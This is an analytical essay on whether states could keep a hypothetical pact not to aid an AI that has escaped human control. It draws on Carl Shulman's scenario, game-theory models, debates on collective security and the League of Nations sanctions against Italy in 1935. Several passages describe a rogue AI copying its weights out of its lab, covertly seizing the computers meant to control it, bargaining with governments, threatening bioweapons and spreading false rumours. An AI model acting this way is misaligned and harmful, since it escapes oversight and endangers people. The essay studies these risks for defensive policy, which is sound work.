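# Could States Keep a Pact Not to Help a Rogue AI? Evidence from the League of Nations, NATO and Sanctions

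## What a pact against helping a rogue AI would promise

A no-aid pact is a treaty, so far hypothetical, in which states would promise not to help any AI that has escaped human control, and to act against states that do. It is meant for a late stage of failure, when the developer's safety measures have not worked and the escaped system is looking for partners. No state has ever had to keep such a promise, but states have made many similar promises about human enemies, and have kept some and broken others.

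On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, described the situation such a treaty would have to cover. An AI system copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the laboratory that built it and runs on servers it controls. It then contacts the leaders of a country that has fallen behind in AI or is on bad terms with the leading powers. It asks for a data centre, or for workers who can build robots, and offers technology in return. The government can check that some of this technology works at once, but it has to take the rest on trust. The leaders also know that if they refuse, another government may accept.

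A no-aid pact is an attempt to fix the answer to that offer in advance, and for every government at once.

### Which systems the pact would cover

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It may still run on its developer's machines, where engineers can retrain it or switch it off. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts outside the control of any human authority. A system that a dictator has ordered to plan an invasion might do more harm than an escaped one, but it is not rogue, because the dictator is giving it orders and other states can threaten or bargain with the dictator.

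There may be more than one rogue AI. Shulman considered a world in which many AI factions, each made up of one or more AI systems acting together for shared goals, struggle for power and coordinate badly. Two escaped systems might then bid against each other for the same government's help. A government might also argue that it is helping one rogue AI in order to stop a worse one. A promise not to help *any* rogue AI rules out that argument. This is a reason to word the promise so broadly, but it might also make some governments reluctant to sign.

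The nearest official term to "rogue AI" is "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The security association ASIS International's summary describes this loss of control as hypothesized and notes that regaining control could be expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines the threshold as the point where "a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". These definitions would not always cover the same cases. Under the institute's definition, a company could lose control of a model that is still on its own servers if the model does damage faster than staff can stop it. A treaty about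 foreign aid to an AI needs the stricter test that nobody anywhere controls the system.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. It also counts three major incidents by early September 2026 in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed software environments meant to contain them. The objection has some merit for the "misaligned" half of the definition, since outsiders can only infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour. It is weaker for the "outside control" half, because inspectors could in principle check whether anyone still has the access to machines needed to shut a system down. Escaping a sandbox is also well short of Shulman's scenario, in which the system keeps running beyond its developer's reach and then negotiates with heads of government.

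### Three kinds of pledge

Collective defence is the most familiar way for states to promise joint action. The members of an alliance agree to help one another if any of them is attacked from outside. NATO is the standard example. Under Article 5 of its 1949 treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, and the others promise to help the victim, by force if necessary.

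Under collective security, all members promise to act against any state that commits aggression, including a fellow member. The pact names no enemy in advance, and every government that signs accepts that it might one day be the target. The League of Nations, founded in 1920, worked on this principle. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, if a member went to war in breach of its commitments, all the others were to cut off trade and finance with it immediately.

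Sanctions require less of states. Participants mostly promise to withhold something from a target, such as weapons, oil, loans or visas. They do not have to fight, and they mostly give up business. A sanctions regime is the set of agreed bans on trade, finance or travel, together with the bodies that monitor them. The United Nations arms embargo on North Korea, in force since 2006, is one part of such a regime. The categories overlap in practice (the League's remedy for aggression was itself an embargo), but they place different burdens on the states that sign.

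A no-aid pact is mainly a sanctions pledge. Its members' central duty would be to refuse a rogue AI data centres, chips, electricity, money and legal shelter. The most important item is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. The AI in Shulman's scenario bargains with governments because it needs more physical infrastructure than it has, and a general refusal would deny it that infrastructure.

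The other half of the pact is a promise to act against states that help a rogue AI. This idea comes from collective security, and the pact would treat such help as the League's Covenant treated aggression. The promise has to cover members of the pact as well as non-members. Without it, each state would promise only not to help a rogue AI itself, and a government that broke its promise would lose little beyond its reputation.

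A pact against helping a rogue AI would differ from ordinary sanctions in two ways. Governments usually impose sanctions to change a target's conduct, and they can lift them when the target gives way. A rogue AI could give way only by returning to human control or shutting down, so there would be very little to negotiate and no obvious stage at which partial relief made sense. The target of an embargo is also normally a state with its own territory, whereas a rogue AI might be running in several countries at once, including a member state whose government does not know it is there.

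Collective defence would be relevant only in extreme cases. Shulman also imagined an AI that threatens governments with biological weapons if they interfere with it. A state that kept its promise under such a threat would want the other signatories to do more than refuse to help the AI, and drafters might have to add a clause on protecting that state. This would make the pact more attractive to exposed states and much more demanding for everybody else.

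### What the drafters would have to settle

If the government in the opening case signed such a pact, the value of its signature would depend first on who counts as the enemy. Treaties of this kind have a trigger, the event or finding that brings their obligations into force. Whether a piece of software has gone rogue is harder to establish than whether an army has crossed a border. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, pointed out that an AI might pose as a human group, such as a criminal syndicate that cannot rent servers from Amazon and wants a government to provide them. A state could then help a rogue AI in good faith. It could also help one knowingly and announce that the system is now under the control of its own ministry of defence and therefore no longer rogue. Somebody needs the authority to decide whether a system is rogue, and the other members have to accept the decision.

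The pact would also have to define what it forbids. Handing over a data centre would obviously count as aid. It is harder to decide whether a state breaks the pact by selling electricity to a company that turns out to be a front, or by using a drug whose formula the AI has published. A total ban on dealing with the AI would stop a government from giving it servers in exchange for secrets, but it would also stop a government from talking to the AI to stall for time or try to learn where it is running.

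Defection here means breaking a pledge to gain something or avoid a loss while others keep theirs. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that China and Russia would see the danger as clearly as anyone. Shulman answered that an AI would have plenty of arguments to offer, and that each government would weigh the chance that another would accept first. If Patel is right, a pact is easy to keep but adds little, because states would refuse to help anyway. A pact is worth negotiating only if Shulman is right, and in that case some signatories will have a real reason to break it.

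Members would also need a way to detect breaches. A large data centre is easier to detect because of its size and heavy power supply. But a state that helps the AI may receive only a file in return, and the AI may be using only a small part of a facility that has an innocent purpose.

Punishment may come too late, because the AI's technology may already have made the offending state richer or better armed by the time the others agree on what it has done. If trade penalties fail, the remaining option is force, and the law on that is only starting to receive attention. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 blog post by Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law bears on using force to stop a rogue AI. Using force against a state that shelters one would go a step further.

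The last thing to settle is which states stay outside the pact. An outsider state is one that has not joined and can supply what the members withhold. *Global, selective, or both?*, a March 2026 article on cooperation in AI governance, argues that only global agreements are useful against arms races in AI-powered weapons, because a single country that starts building gives the others an incentive to follow. A no-aid pact would have a different and perhaps worse weakness. If one country's data centres are enough for the AI, that country's help undoes the compliance of all the rest, even if no other country follows. This makes it a weakest-link problem, so the number of countries that could supply enough is among the most important facts about the pact. If only a handful could, the treaty needs those countries far more than it needs universal membership.

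### What has been proposed

No government or author appears to have published a full draft of a no-aid pact. Most draft AI treaties restrict the building of dangerous AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes a draft *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which would limit how much compute anyone may use to develop advanced systems. Its preamble lists uncontrolled AI systems, alongside human misuse, as a source of danger to global security, but the remedy it points to is preventing their premature development. The draft on the website If Anyone Builds It also restricts development, and its first article commits the parties not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes a similar approach, and its references include the Washington naval treaty of 1922 and the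 American-Soviet agreements on missiles, all of which limited what states could build or keep for themselves.

Arms-control treaties contain promises not to help. The nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, promise not to help other states make or acquire nuclear weapons. A no-aid pact would differ because the AI system already exists and is itself asking for help.

The emphasis on prevention is reasonable. If an escaped superintelligence would be unstoppable from its first day, a treaty on how to deal with it afterwards would be useless. A no-aid pact makes sense for an AI in a middle range, capable enough to have something worth offering but weak enough to need a government's help. Shulman made a related point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that the more an AI can strengthen each ally, the fewer allies it needs. Nobody knows how long a real system would spend in the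 middle range, or whether it would pass through it.

One proposal, Carayannis and Draper's Universal Global Peace Treaty (2022), does start from the prospect of an AI at war, whether a state uses a superintelligence to seek global domination or a superintelligence seeks it on its own behalf. The treaty would commit states not to declare or wage war on one another, especially by nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber means, and to take complaints of breaches to the United Nations. Carayannis and Draper suggest that it enter into force once 40 UN members have ratified it. An optional protocol would commit states to ending their internal conflicts by negotiation, and a companion convention would ban cyberweapons and weapons that use superintelligence.

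Carayannis and Draper base their expectation of compliance on a 2017 study by Mantilla of why Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. In the archives Mantilla found self-interest mixed with concern for world opinion. British officials, for example, stressed that Britain ought to lead as a civilized state. Mantilla calls this mixture "conforming instrumentalism", and Carayannis and Draper extend the idea from states to the AI. They hope a superintelligence would take a widely ratified peace treaty as evidence of what humanity values and would hesitate to incur the stigma of breaking it. They also raise the possibility of inviting a young superintelligence to sign.

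The part about states is useful because it gives one reason a government might keep a promise that goes against its interests. The part about the AI is much weaker. A misaligned AI has goals that its makers would reject, and there is no particular reason to expect it to care about stigma. In an earlier version of the argument, *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) still hopes that the strategy might influence an AI with agency of its own, but concedes that it "cannot cope with non-state actors". A rogue AI is a non-state actor. The treaty also wouldn't cover the government in Shulman's scenario, because it would restrain governments from attacking one another, and that government only builds a data centre for a customer.

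Existing binding law is even further from such a pact. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, was the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not specifically address AI's potential existential risk.

The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have recently reached some smaller agreements. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) reported. Members of a no-aid pact would need a similar channel to warn one another of an escape. In November, in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions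 that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement limits how each state uses its own systems but doesn't address whether either would help someone else's. The two leaders also seem unequally willing to go further. At the same talks, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. A no-aid pact would not require either country to regulate its own AI companies, so it might win support in Washington more easily than a cap on development, although the inspections needed to enforce it could provoke much of the same resistance.

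## What a rogue AI could offer a state, and when a promise to refuse would hold

A government that had signed a no-aid pact would still have to decide how to respond to a rogue AI's offer. Its decision would depend on how good the offer was, how dangerous it looked, and what the government expected other governments to do. Carl Shulman discussed all of this in his 2023 conversation with Patel, mostly from the AI's point of view.

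### Shulman's argument

Shulman's scenario starts with distrust between the great powers. They race one another instead of agreeing on precautions, which is partly why misaligned AI gets loose. The same distrust makes the AI's technology valuable. AI-run factories and robots could expand a country's industry, and soon afterwards its army, so quickly that a major power without them would be "helpless" against one that had them. Governments that had fallen behind would give a great deal to catch up. Shulman thought that if the United States and its allies were in the lead, an AI might approach an isolated state such as North Korea, but also China or Russia.

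A rogue AI could offer a state valuable knowledge in exchange for the buildings, machines and workers it lacks. It can copy that knowledge at almost no cost, and Shulman guessed that the intellectual property in such a system might be worth as much as the planet. The AI could get some of what it needs through crime, since North Korea already raises revenue by stealing cryptocurrency and an AI could hire people with stolen money. But a few tens of billions of stolen dollars wouldn't be enough to build a national army, and large server farms are few and easy to identify. A government can provide a site and a workforce, and can defend them.

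The AI can also point out that if the government refuses, the leading powers will keep pulling ahead and some other government or organisation may take the deal. On that view, refusing leaves the country facing the same danger without the technology.

A rogue AI could also back its offer with threats. Shulman focused on biological weapons because they need much less equipment than nuclear ones. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed about 50,000 people and achieved little with the biology of its day, but he expected advanced AI to be far more capable. An AI that could kill most of humanity would have a deterrent comparable to a superpower's, and governments would hesitate to bomb its servers. It could also release a slow-acting disease and treat only the people who submitted, or threaten leaders personally after hacking to find out where they were.

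In the scenario Shulman treated as central, the AI secretly takes over the computers that are supposed to control it, and people keep building robots and data centres for it because everything seems to be going well. It never needs to bargain with an outside government. It would move earlier and more openly if it feared discovery or expected a newer model to replace it. A no-aid pact helps only if the AI moves early, when it is in a hurry and still depends on human supply chains. Shulman agreed that this dependence would constrain it somewhat.

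### Would any government be so foolish?

Patel doubted that any government would accept such a "faustian bargain". He had made a similar point about threats, arguing that a government should prefer losing most of its population to losing all power to an AI, because the AI's demands are only a step towards taking over.

Shulman thought that leaders facing threats would be comparing certain death now with a promise that might be true. He also thought the AI would have respectable arguments for its offer. It could say that it never elected the officials whose rules it was made to follow, that it had no particular hostility to people, and that keeping humanity alive and treating its partners well would require little of it. He found this last claim "not totally unbelievable", and a government would have no good way to check it. The AI might also negotiate better than any human politician and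 know far more about the person it was negotiating with.

Patel then gave an example that supported Shulman's side. Lyndon Johnson spent decades convincing conservative and racist politicians, many of them very shrewd, that he was an ally of the southern cause. They promoted and funded him, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected.

Shulman's historical example was the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors were too few to defeat the whole Aztec empire alone, but their weapons let them win local battles, and peoples with grievances against the empire joined them. Most of the fighters who brought the empire down were locals, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them too. The case shows that people may side with a dangerous newcomer against a neighbour they already hate. It is a weaker guide to how governments would act today, because they can read about what happened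 to such allies, which the Aztecs' enemies had little idea of. Shulman also said that people put up a lot of resistance to persuasion, and that none of the AI's tools was guaranteed to work.

Patel's objection is strongest if a government believes both that accepting a rogue AI's offer would bring disaster and that refusing would prevent it. Shulman mostly challenges the second belief.

### Why the AI's promises may be worth little

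A rogue AI would deliver part of its offer to a state in advance and promise the rest. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, gives a reason to discount the promise. He uses a standard model of war from the political scientist James Fearon.

Two sides, A and B, dispute resources worth 1. They can agree on a split or fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the fighting has not destroyed. If A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a share *c* of the resources, war is worth *p*(1 − *c*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) to B. With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Both should therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. The width of that range always equals *c*, the share that war would destroy.

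So two rational enemies should always be able to find a deal, and Goldstein asks why they sometimes don't. One reason is that they disagree about the odds. If A believes it has an 80% chance of winning and B believes the odds are even, A wants at least 0.64 and B wants at least 0.4, which adds up to 1.04, more than the whole pot. Goldstein expects such disagreement to be common between humans and AI, because scores on AI benchmarks don't translate into chances of victory, there has been no such war to learn from, and both sides have reasons to bluff. He also thinks many people would be overconfident because they assume AI systems will always be docile.

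The other reason is that power can shift after the deal, which is a problem even if both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose that a government and a rogue AI start at even odds and agree to share everything equally. The government builds the promised data centre, and the AI's chance of winning a fight rises to 0.9. War is now worth 0.72 to the AI and 0.08 to the government. The AI would do better to fight than to keep to its half, and the government would have to accept almost any new terms. Since the government can foresee this, it should not put much weight on the original promise, even if the AI meant it at the time.

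Some bargains themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein uses Fearon's example of the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that would give a decisive advantage to whichever side held it, so no division of it was stable. He thinks negotiations over whether an AI may improve itself, or whether people may keep an off-switch, would have the same problem. So would a deal involving a data centre, because by handing one over, the government would give the AI the means to stop keeping its side of the deal.

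The AI could try to solve this problem by delivering its technology in instalments, or by delivering all of it first. It might also want a good reputation if it hoped to deal with other governments later. But these arrangements work only while the AI still needs something, and an AI that expects to be self-sufficient soon has little use for a reputation. The government could keep control of the power supply, but then the AI would be giving up much of what it wanted from the deal.

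Goldstein restricts the model to AI of roughly human-level power. An AI far stronger than humanity might not bargain with people, just as people do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. Roughly human-level power is also close to the middle range in which a no-aid pact makes sense.

One of his recommendations resembles such a pact, but another conflicts with it. He suggests that other countries could credibly promise to intervene if AI systems tried to overthrow a weak state's government, which is close to the pact's promise to act. But he also wants people and AI systems to trade, with property and contract rights for the AI, because both sides would then have more to lose from war. A total ban on dealing with rogue AI would remove that reason for restraint. A defender of the pact could reply that trade keeps the peace only if it doesn't also give the AI the means to win a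 war, and selling it compute may well do that.

### When a government would refuse

A government might distrust the AI completely and still accept, because the advance payment is large or because refusing looks pointless. A simple inequality separates these considerations. The government refuses when

*h·v* < *d·L* + *q·F*

The left side is the expected gain, where *v* is the value of the offer and *h* is the chance that the AI delivers. On the right, *d* is how much this government's help raises the chance of catastrophe, and *L* is what the government would lose in one. The last term is the penalty under the pact, where *q* is the chance that other states detect the help and *F* is the size of the penalty they would then impose.

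Suppose a rogue AI's offer is worth 20 to a government, the chance of delivery is 0.5, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. The expected gain from helping is 10. If the government's help would raise the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points (*d* = 0.3), the expected loss is 30, so the government refuses without any treaty, as in the world Patel describes.

Now let *d* be 0.02, because the government thinks others would accept anyway. The expected loss falls to 2, and the penalty term has to exceed 8 to make up the difference. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 16. With a 20% chance, it must be more than 40, or twice the value of the whole offer. These numbers give an idea of how much detection and punishment a pact would need, but whether a real pact could achieve that is a separate problem.

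The AI is the same in both cases. The catastrophe would be just as bad in the second case, and may be much more likely, but this one government's decision adds less to the risk. "Others may accept" is therefore the most important part of the AI's pitch, because it works even on a government that fully understands the danger.

Suppose that help from any one state raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.3, and that help from a second state makes no further difference. If the government thinks there is a probability *a* that someone else will help, its own help raises the chance of catastrophe by only 0.3 × (1 − *a*). With the other numbers unchanged and no penalty, it refuses as long as *a* is below two thirds. With two states involved, the payoffs to one of them are as follows.

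| | The other state refuses | The other state helps |
|---|---|---|
| This state refuses | 0 | −30 |
| This state helps | −20 | −20 |

Each state does best by matching the other's choice to refuse or help the AI, and both are best off if both refuse. This is an assurance problem, also known as a stag hunt. If each state expects the other to help, both will help. Goldstein uses the same kind of game to model the choice between limited and total war. There too, mutual restraint is best for everyone, and a player should show restraint only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

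This is an old difficulty in international relations. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis begins by observing that without a sovereign above them, even states content with the status quo have trouble reaching their goals. A pact could help without punishing anyone. If it lowered each government's estimate of *a* from 80% to 40%, governments with these payoffs would switch from accepting to refusing.

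Reassurance would not work on a desperate government. If the offer were worth 80 to it instead of 20, its expected gain would be 40, more than the expected loss of 30 even if every other state refused. The penalty term would then have to exceed 10 to deter it. Another approach is to reduce *v*, for instance by sharing advanced technology with countries that have fallen behind, so that the AI has less to offer them.

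Threats make refusal less attractive. If the government sees a 10% chance that the AI will punish a refusal with a harm worth 100, that adds 10 to the left side. The government in the first case still refuses, because the right side is 30 and the left side is now only 20. In the second case, the penalty term has to exceed 18 instead of 8 for the government to refuse. The other members could offset some of this by promising protection, if anyone believed they could provide it.

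The numbers are all invented, and the result is sensitive to some of them. If a catastrophe means human extinction, a loss of 100 against an offer of 20 may seem absurdly low. With *L* at 1,000, even an added risk of 0.02 outweighs the gain, and the government refuses without a treaty. But a leader who expects to be overthrown next month, or killed for refusing, may care much more about the offer than about what happens to the world in ten years. The AI would also try to influence every estimate in the inequality, arguing that it was sure to deliver, that the danger was small and that a rival had already said yes.

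The penalty might also become less credible over time, perhaps within a year. Shulman expected the AI's allies to become too dangerous to attack rather quickly. He pointed to the wars between the United States and Iraq, where better-aimed weapons gave the Americans a casualty ratio of perhaps 100 to 1 in the initial fighting, and he thought AI might find the hidden submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. Other governments would then have a strong reason to strike first, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which is Goldstein's example of a war begun to prevent a shift in power.

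### When one defection is enough

Even if each government is very likely to refuse, the chance that all of them refuse may be much lower. Suppose ten states could each supply what the AI needs, and each has a 95% chance of refusing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With three such states it is about 86%, and with twenty about 36%. For a 95% chance that all ten refuse, each would need about a 99.5% chance of refusing.

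The weakest-link problem is so severe because the AI may need only the one state in twenty that gives in, whereas an ordinary embargo can do a lot of damage to its target with 95% compliance. The risk also grows over time, because the AI can ask again after an election or a coup. If ten states each had to refuse two separate offers, the chance that they would refuse every offer would be the same 36% as for twenty states that each had to refuse once.

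The average probability of refusal can also be misleading. If nine states each refuse with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.5, the average is about 0.94, but all ten refuse only 46% of the time. The AI would presumably go to the tenth state first. Making the other nine slightly more reliable would help little.

But one defector is enough only if it has or can get enough compute and electricity, and can keep the site running long enough for the AI to become hard to stop. Some states may be willing to help but unable to. North Korea might be among the quickest to accept, but it would have to import most of the chips for a large data centre, so it might also be among the slowest to build one. The pact can survive one defection if the AI needs several partners, or if other states can cut off a single partner's supplies or destroy the site in time. It then works more like an ordinary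 embargo, in which each extra participant helps. The pact is less likely to survive a defection if the AI is more capable, because the AI can then do more with one ally.

The governments' decisions would also not be independent. They would be looking at much the same evidence, and a frightening incident might make them all more determined at once. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, the chance that all ten refused would be 95%, compared with 60% if they were independent. Rivalry could instead lower it below 60%, if one government's refusal made the deal more valuable to its neighbour. Whatever the pattern, if each of the ten states refuses with probability 0.95, the chance that they all refuse is between 50% and 95%.

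The assurance problem makes governments' decisions depend on one another in another way, because a government that hears that a rival has accepted will raise its estimate of *a* and may then accept too. A false rumour would have the same effect, so the AI would have good reason to start one. It could tell each of five governments that the other four were about to sign. Members could defend against this if they had a way to show one another quickly that they had not accepted, which might be one of the cheaper things a pact could provide. Historical records of how often allies keep their word give some idea of whether 0.95 is reasonable, though no ally has had to choose under quite these conditions.

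### Can states act together against an offender?

The penalty term depends on other states imposing the penalty. International relations scholars have argued for decades about whether states would do so, in debates over collective security. Advocates see collective security as a basic condition for lasting peace and critics see it as a pipe dream, according to the publisher's description of *Collective Security beyond the Cold War* (1994), which includes both sides.

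John Mearsheimer made the best-known case against collective security in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, published in the winter of 1994–95. He belongs to the realist school of political science, which holds that states must look after their own security because nobody else will. He argued that collective security requires states to renounce aggression, to treat an attack on anyone as an attack on themselves, and to trust that others will do the same. He objected that the theory does not explain how states that fear each other come to have that trust, and that states that rely on the system may be left without allies or adequate arms if it fails.

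He also listed practical obstacles, several of which carry over to a pact against helping a rogue AI. States are reluctant to fight their friends, and he could not imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel, whatever the international community had decided. States also try to leave the burden to others. They are slow to act, and the United States took more than six months to assemble the coalition to free Kuwait. Democracies in particular dislike promising in advance to fight, because they want to debate each war when it comes.

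Another of Mearsheimer's arguments may be even more damaging to the case for a no-aid pact. He faulted theorists of cooperation for treating cheating as the main obstacle, when states also care about who gains more. Even if every state complied with the pact, the leading powers would stay ahead in AI, and a country that is behind would have given up what might be its only chance to catch up.

In *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?*, Betts (1992) raised the possibility that collective security arrangements produce wars instead of preventing them. If every state promises to act against any offender, a local conflict can become a general one. Stephen Walt is blunter in his column *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support* (2025), writing that the traditional version of collective security cannot have died because "it was never alive". He writes that it wrongly assumed that aggressors would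 be easy to identify and that other states would agree on who they were.

The main replies came from Charles and Clifford Kupchan, who favour a looser form of collective security. Charles Kupchan, quoted in Andreatta's *Collective Security* (1996), argues that it deters better than the ordinary balance of power because an aggressor faces a coalition with "preponderant rather than merely equivalent power". In 1991 the Kupchans had proposed a security structure for Europe modelled on the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe. Humphreys's *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics* lists this among several such proposals made after the Cold War. In the original Concert, the great powers that had defeated Napoleon, together with France, took joint responsibility for keeping the peace and tried to settle changes by consensus, but they had no binding duty to intervene. Andreatta credits the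 Concert with one of the longest periods of peace in European history, though it collapsed when governments stopped following its rules.

Mearsheimer replied that the Kupchans set out the flaws of collective security and then abandoned it for a concert, which is fundamentally different. His opponents could say that he was attacking a position few of them held. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, decline to defend what the Kupchans call "ideal collective security" and expect states to cooperate only if they have significant interests in common. Preventing an AI from overthrowing every government would seem to be such an interest.

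Andreatta tries to find a position between the two camps. He separates a maximalist version of collective security, in which every member must act against every aggression, from a minimalist one, in which states decide case by case. In his example of ten imaginary aggressions, the balance of power might produce a response to five and the minimalist version to seven or eight, while the maximalist version requires a response to all ten. The minimalist version achieves less, but a single failure does not discredit it.

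A no-aid pact would need states both to punish offenders and to refuse to help a rogue AI themselves. A few strong states may be enough to punish an offender by cutting off its chips or destroying its data centre, and the rest can stay out of it. But if the AI needs only one helper, the pact fails even when seven or eight states out of ten refuse. Mearsheimer's doubts about whether everyone will join in are therefore less worrying for enforcement than they look, but they still apply to the promise not to help.

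Toda Peace Institute's *The Case for Collective Security in Europe After the War in Ukraine* argues that without collective security, states are under permanent pressure to become more powerful, which leads to arms races. In Shulman's scenario, that pressure makes a lagging government badly want the technology. With less pressure, *v*, the value of the AI's offer, would be smaller.

If only a few states could supply enough compute, a concert of powers looks like the more natural model. World Politics Review's *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone* describes Charles Kupchan and Richard Haass's proposal for a global concert of the United States, China, the European Union, Russia, Japan and India. They concede that its shared norms would be shallower, but that might matter less for a pact with one narrow purpose.

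The members of a concert are the hardest states to punish. Ruggie (1995), another of Mearsheimer's critics, describes the United Nations as a hybrid, a collective security body built on a concert. The permanent members of the Security Council can use it against others, but nobody can use it against them. Kissinger (1994) argues in *Diplomacy* that collective security has never defeated an aggression that involved a major power. In the inequality, *F* is close to zero for the states with the most compute to offer. With the numbers used above, such a state would refuse only if it put the chance of someone else accepting below two thirds, so a pact among great powers would have to rely much more on reassurance than on punishment.

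## The League of Nations and Italy's invasion of Abyssinia

The League of Nations used the economic sanctions in its Covenant only once, against Italy, a great power with a permanent seat on the League's Council. In October 1935, Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member that many Europeans then called Abyssinia, and about fifty governments cut off part of their trade with Italy. Italy still conquered Ethiopia in seven months, and the League gave up the sanctions in July 1936. Most members had done what they had agreed to do, so this is mainly a case of weak promises and only in small part one of broken promises.

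### Who decides that a member has broken the Covenant

On paper, Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations left governments very little choice. A member that went to war in breach of its commitments would "ipso facto be deemed to have committed an act of war" against all the others. The other members undertook to break off trade and finance with it at once, stop contacts between its people and their own, and stop its dealings with people in countries outside the League. They also promised to help one another with the losses that sanctions would cause. The article was weaker on military action, because the Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute.

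The article did not say who would decide whether a breach had happened. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a paper published in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review shortly after the Locarno treaties of 1925, describes the argument over this in the League's first two years. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia thought that only the Council could decide this and order members to act. Italy's delegate, Carlo Schanzer, agreed that letting each state decide for itself would be dangerous. The Dutch delegate wanted every government to be free to judge, and Britain supported him. Lord Robert Cecil, who represented South Africa, also supported him, but thought that members would be morally bound to act together once the Council told them the duty had arisen.

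The Scandinavian governments wanted the Council to be able to let an endangered member keep up some trade with the offender. Sweden's government explained that a great power under blockade might occupy a small neighbour to protect its supplies.

The supporters of national judgement won. On 4 October 1921 the Assembly, in which every member had a vote, adopted nineteen resolutions as provisional guidance on Article 16. Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions* preserves the full text from a New Zealand newspaper, which printed it in December 1935 because the resolutions had become important. The fourth resolution gave each member the duty "to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred, but added that a member would break the treaty if it neglected its duties under Article 16. A government that accepted there had been a breach therefore had to act, though it could still deny that there had been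 one.

Other resolutions replaced the immediate and total break required by the Covenant with a gradual one that governments would negotiate when the time came. The Council would recommend a starting date and a joint plan, and some states could delay their part if this helped the plan or reduced their losses. The pressure could become stricter over time, and members could use a naval blockade in special circumstances and cut civilian food supplies only as an extreme measure. They were also to seek the cooperation of states outside the League, and to pass the necessary laws in advance so that they could act at short notice.

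### The invasion and the finding against Italy

The crisis began at Walwal, a group of wells in the Ogaden region, where Italian and Ethiopian troops fought on 5 December 1934. According to *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936), Ethiopia said that Walwal was about 100 kilometres inside its territory and asked for arbitration under a 1928 treaty. Italy said that Walwal belonged to Italian Somaliland and demanded an apology and compensation.

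The League had most of a year's warning before Italy invaded. Ethiopia took the dispute to the League in January 1935 and again in March, when it complained that Italy was shipping soldiers and war material to its East African colonies. The Council postponed the matter while the parties negotiated. Cristiano Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* dates the start of the Italian build-up to January and puts the resulting army at more than half a million men.

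On 3 September the arbitrators found neither government responsible for Walwal. According to the League of Nations' *The League from Year to Year (1935)* (1936), Italy announced the next day that Ethiopia had systematically violated its treaties. A Council committee drew up a peace plan, which Ethiopia accepted and Italy rejected. On 3 October Italian troops crossed the border.

The League then moved fast. On 7 October every Council member except Italy declared that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant, and within days fifty states in the Assembly had taken the same view. TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions* gives the result as fifty votes to one, with Albania, Austria and Hungary abstaining, though the Canadian volume lists Austria and Hungary as dissenting. All three were close to Italy or dependent on it. The 1921 resolution had left each government to judge whether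 a state had broken the Covenant, which did little harm in this case because an army had openly invaded a member state.

Italy still used the resolution to protest when Britain arranged military support from France, Greece, Turkey and Yugoslavia in case Italy retaliated. Italy said the agreements had no basis. In the part of the protest reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, it argued that the League as such had never decided on sanctions and that each government had acted on its own decision.

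### What members agreed and what they carried out

A Co-ordination Committee of the participating states worked out the sanctions, and a smaller Committee of Eighteen did most of the detailed work. The Co-ordination Committee adopted five proposals between 11 and 19 October. Ireland wrote them into law, and the Irish Statute Book's *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee* (1935) has the text. Proposal I banned arms exports to Italy and lifted existing bans on arms for Ethiopia. Proposal II banned loans and credit to the Italian government and to anyone in Italian territory. Proposal III banned imports of Italian goods, even under existing contracts, with an exception for gold and silver. Proposal IV banned exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber, tin, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron and various metals used in alloys. Under Proposal V, members would help one another make up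 for lost business, for instance by buying from each other what they had bought from Italy.

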